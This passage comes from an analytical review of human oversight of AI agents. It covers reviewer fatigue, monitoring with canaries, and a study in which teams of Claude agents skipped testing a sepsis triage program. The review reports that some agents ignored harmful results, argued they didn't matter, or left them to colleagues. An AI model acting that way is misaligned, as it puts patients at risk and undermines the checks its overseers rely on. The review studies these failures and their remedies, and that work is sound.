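The evidence supports some steps better than others. The dangerous-command test is consistent with the claim that people approve requests without reading them and get worse as requests pile up, though "degrades" is a less apt word because most of the testers' failure was present early in the session. Habits from earlier use might explain that early failure, as might the design of the request, which requires a decision that most people never found worth making. The evidence for lasting loss of skill includes the Polish colonoscopy study, despite its uncertainties, and people's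 own accounts of losing concentration. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of people disengaging but doesn't refute it.

No experiment has yet demonstrated the feedback loop, but its starting point is sound. A developer who learned from approvals alone would learn very little about safety. If users approve 97% of safe commands and, like the testers, 86% of dangerous ones, an approval raises the odds that a command was safe by only about 12%. Rejections are more informative, because a dangerous command is between four and five times as likely to be rejected as a safe one.

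Mitchell and colleagues propose an inventory of supports, and want companies to combine several of them:

- Friction at important moments, such as recording one's own view before seeing the agent's.
- Fewer and better decisions, with limits on what the agent may do alone, automatic checks for routine matters, and review of a whole unit of work at once.
- Monitoring of the reviewers, including planted errors known as canaries.
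- Regular practice without AI, and training in what errors to expect.
- Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Separate roles, so that the person who approves the output isn't the one who benefits from it.

Adding friction has had mixed results, like other cognitive forcing steps, and with hundreds of requests a day even a ten-second pause would take up a lot of time. Users are more willing to reject plans, which supports reviewing work in larger units, but the alarm task shows that people can also make a plan worse when they review it. Rotation improved monitoring in the flight simulator. None of the agent studies here tested separate roles or breaks.

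Canaries are among the most promising items because they measure how often reviewers catch bad requests, which approval rates don't show. If a reviewer sees 200 requests a day and one in 100 is a canary, it takes five working weeks to collect 50, and an estimated catch rate of 17% would still have a standard error of about five percentage points. Pooling results across a whole team would be quicker and less intrusive. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could misuse it, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of serving its purpose.

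They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem, and they reply that tools can't fix overlong shifts or bad incentives. That is true, but the August figures suggest that for routine commands an automatic check may achieve far more than any support for a human reader. Some of the paper's own proposals are consistent with this, since automatic checks and limits on autonomy protect people's attention by requiring less of it.

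A third objection is that better alignment, meaning agents that reliably do what people want, will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no one has shown this and that current rules require oversight anyway. Some evidence also suggests that agents built on a well-behaved model can still behave badly as a team.

### Teams that checked less than a single agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to make the program catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

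Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. No program could catch 27 of them and stay within budget, because that would cost at least $1,445 per patient and the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

In one arrangement, a single agent wrote the whole program. In another, the basic team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The coding agents could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model.

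With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only five points and one point for the last two. In a second task, recommending 50 news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. So neither a model's behaviour on its own nor its team's behaviour on another task predicted how its team would behave.

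A person approving each action probably would not have prevented the sepsis failure, because writing any one part of a program looks harmless. The danger appeared only when someone ran the finished program on patient data and counted the missed cases.

Srinivasan and colleagues therefore looked for that check by having another AI read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. With Mythos Preview, teams ran this test less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents who could have run it. Teams also noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they noticed it. Some agents ignored the problem, argued that it didn't matter or left it to a colleague.

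### What restored the checking

The researchers then changed the team's rules. The table shows how many points each change added to the basic team's safety score, averaged over the five models. The news score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
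| Named safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, responsible for the safety of the complete system and allowed to change any file. The specification was a document in which the manager stated the safety requirements before dividing the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy, but it closed only about two-thirds of the gap on the news task, where the lead alone had almost no effect.

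Group chat helped inconsistently. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points, nearly the whole gap, but did nothing for two other models. Critique did not reliably help, whether each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system wasn't enough either. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did making coders refer all concerns to the manager.

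In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and an AI judge rated the proposals' ethics from 1 to 7. The older model Opus 4.1 again scored lower in a team than alone. With an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command, its teams scored higher than the single agent, and adding a written specification raised their scores further. Most other models showed smaller gaps.

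The safety scores call for caution because they count only one kind of error. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, at four times the target cost. The written specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it simply made the agents more cautious. In signal detection terms, that is a shift in the team's response bias. The reported gains don't show whether the programs became better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

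The single agent was also an imperfect standard. Because no program can catch more than 100% of cases, the published gains imply that Mythos Preview's single agent caught at most about 75% on average, and its basic team at most 16%, or about four of the 28 patients. Thrift alone does not explain such a low figure well, because treating 14 patients picked at random, which the budget allowed, would also have caught about four. Perhaps the parts did not work together properly, which a test of the complete program would have revealed.

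### How far the likeness to people goes

Srinivasan and colleagues call the cause diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for one source of social loafing. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, which was not significant. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but not the agents' behaviour, so even the 84% figure doesn't prove that skipped checks caused the harm. The AI that labelled the transcripts also had access to each program's score, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

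Telling every agent to take responsibility was about as unreliable as telling Skitka's students to verify the aid's advice. The safety lead could fix a problem directly, whereas Skitka's co-pilots had no button to press, so a duty seems to help more when it comes with the power to act.

But these agents had not worked with flawless colleagues long enough to become complacent. They did not get bored, and nothing in the experiment shows that they were saving effort. A simpler explanation is that each coder did what it was told. The manager had assigned it one part, developers train agents to stay within their instructions, and no agent had been told to test the whole. An agent working alone had that job by default. On this account, naming a safety lead helped because it gave the job to a member of the team.

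The two explanations call for different remedies, and an experiment could separate them. Researchers could give two agents the same complete task and tell only one that a colleague is also checking the result. If that agent checked less, its behaviour would resemble social loafing. To test for complacency, they could have one agent review 50 sound pieces of work followed by a faulty one, and compare it with an agent that sees the faulty piece first.
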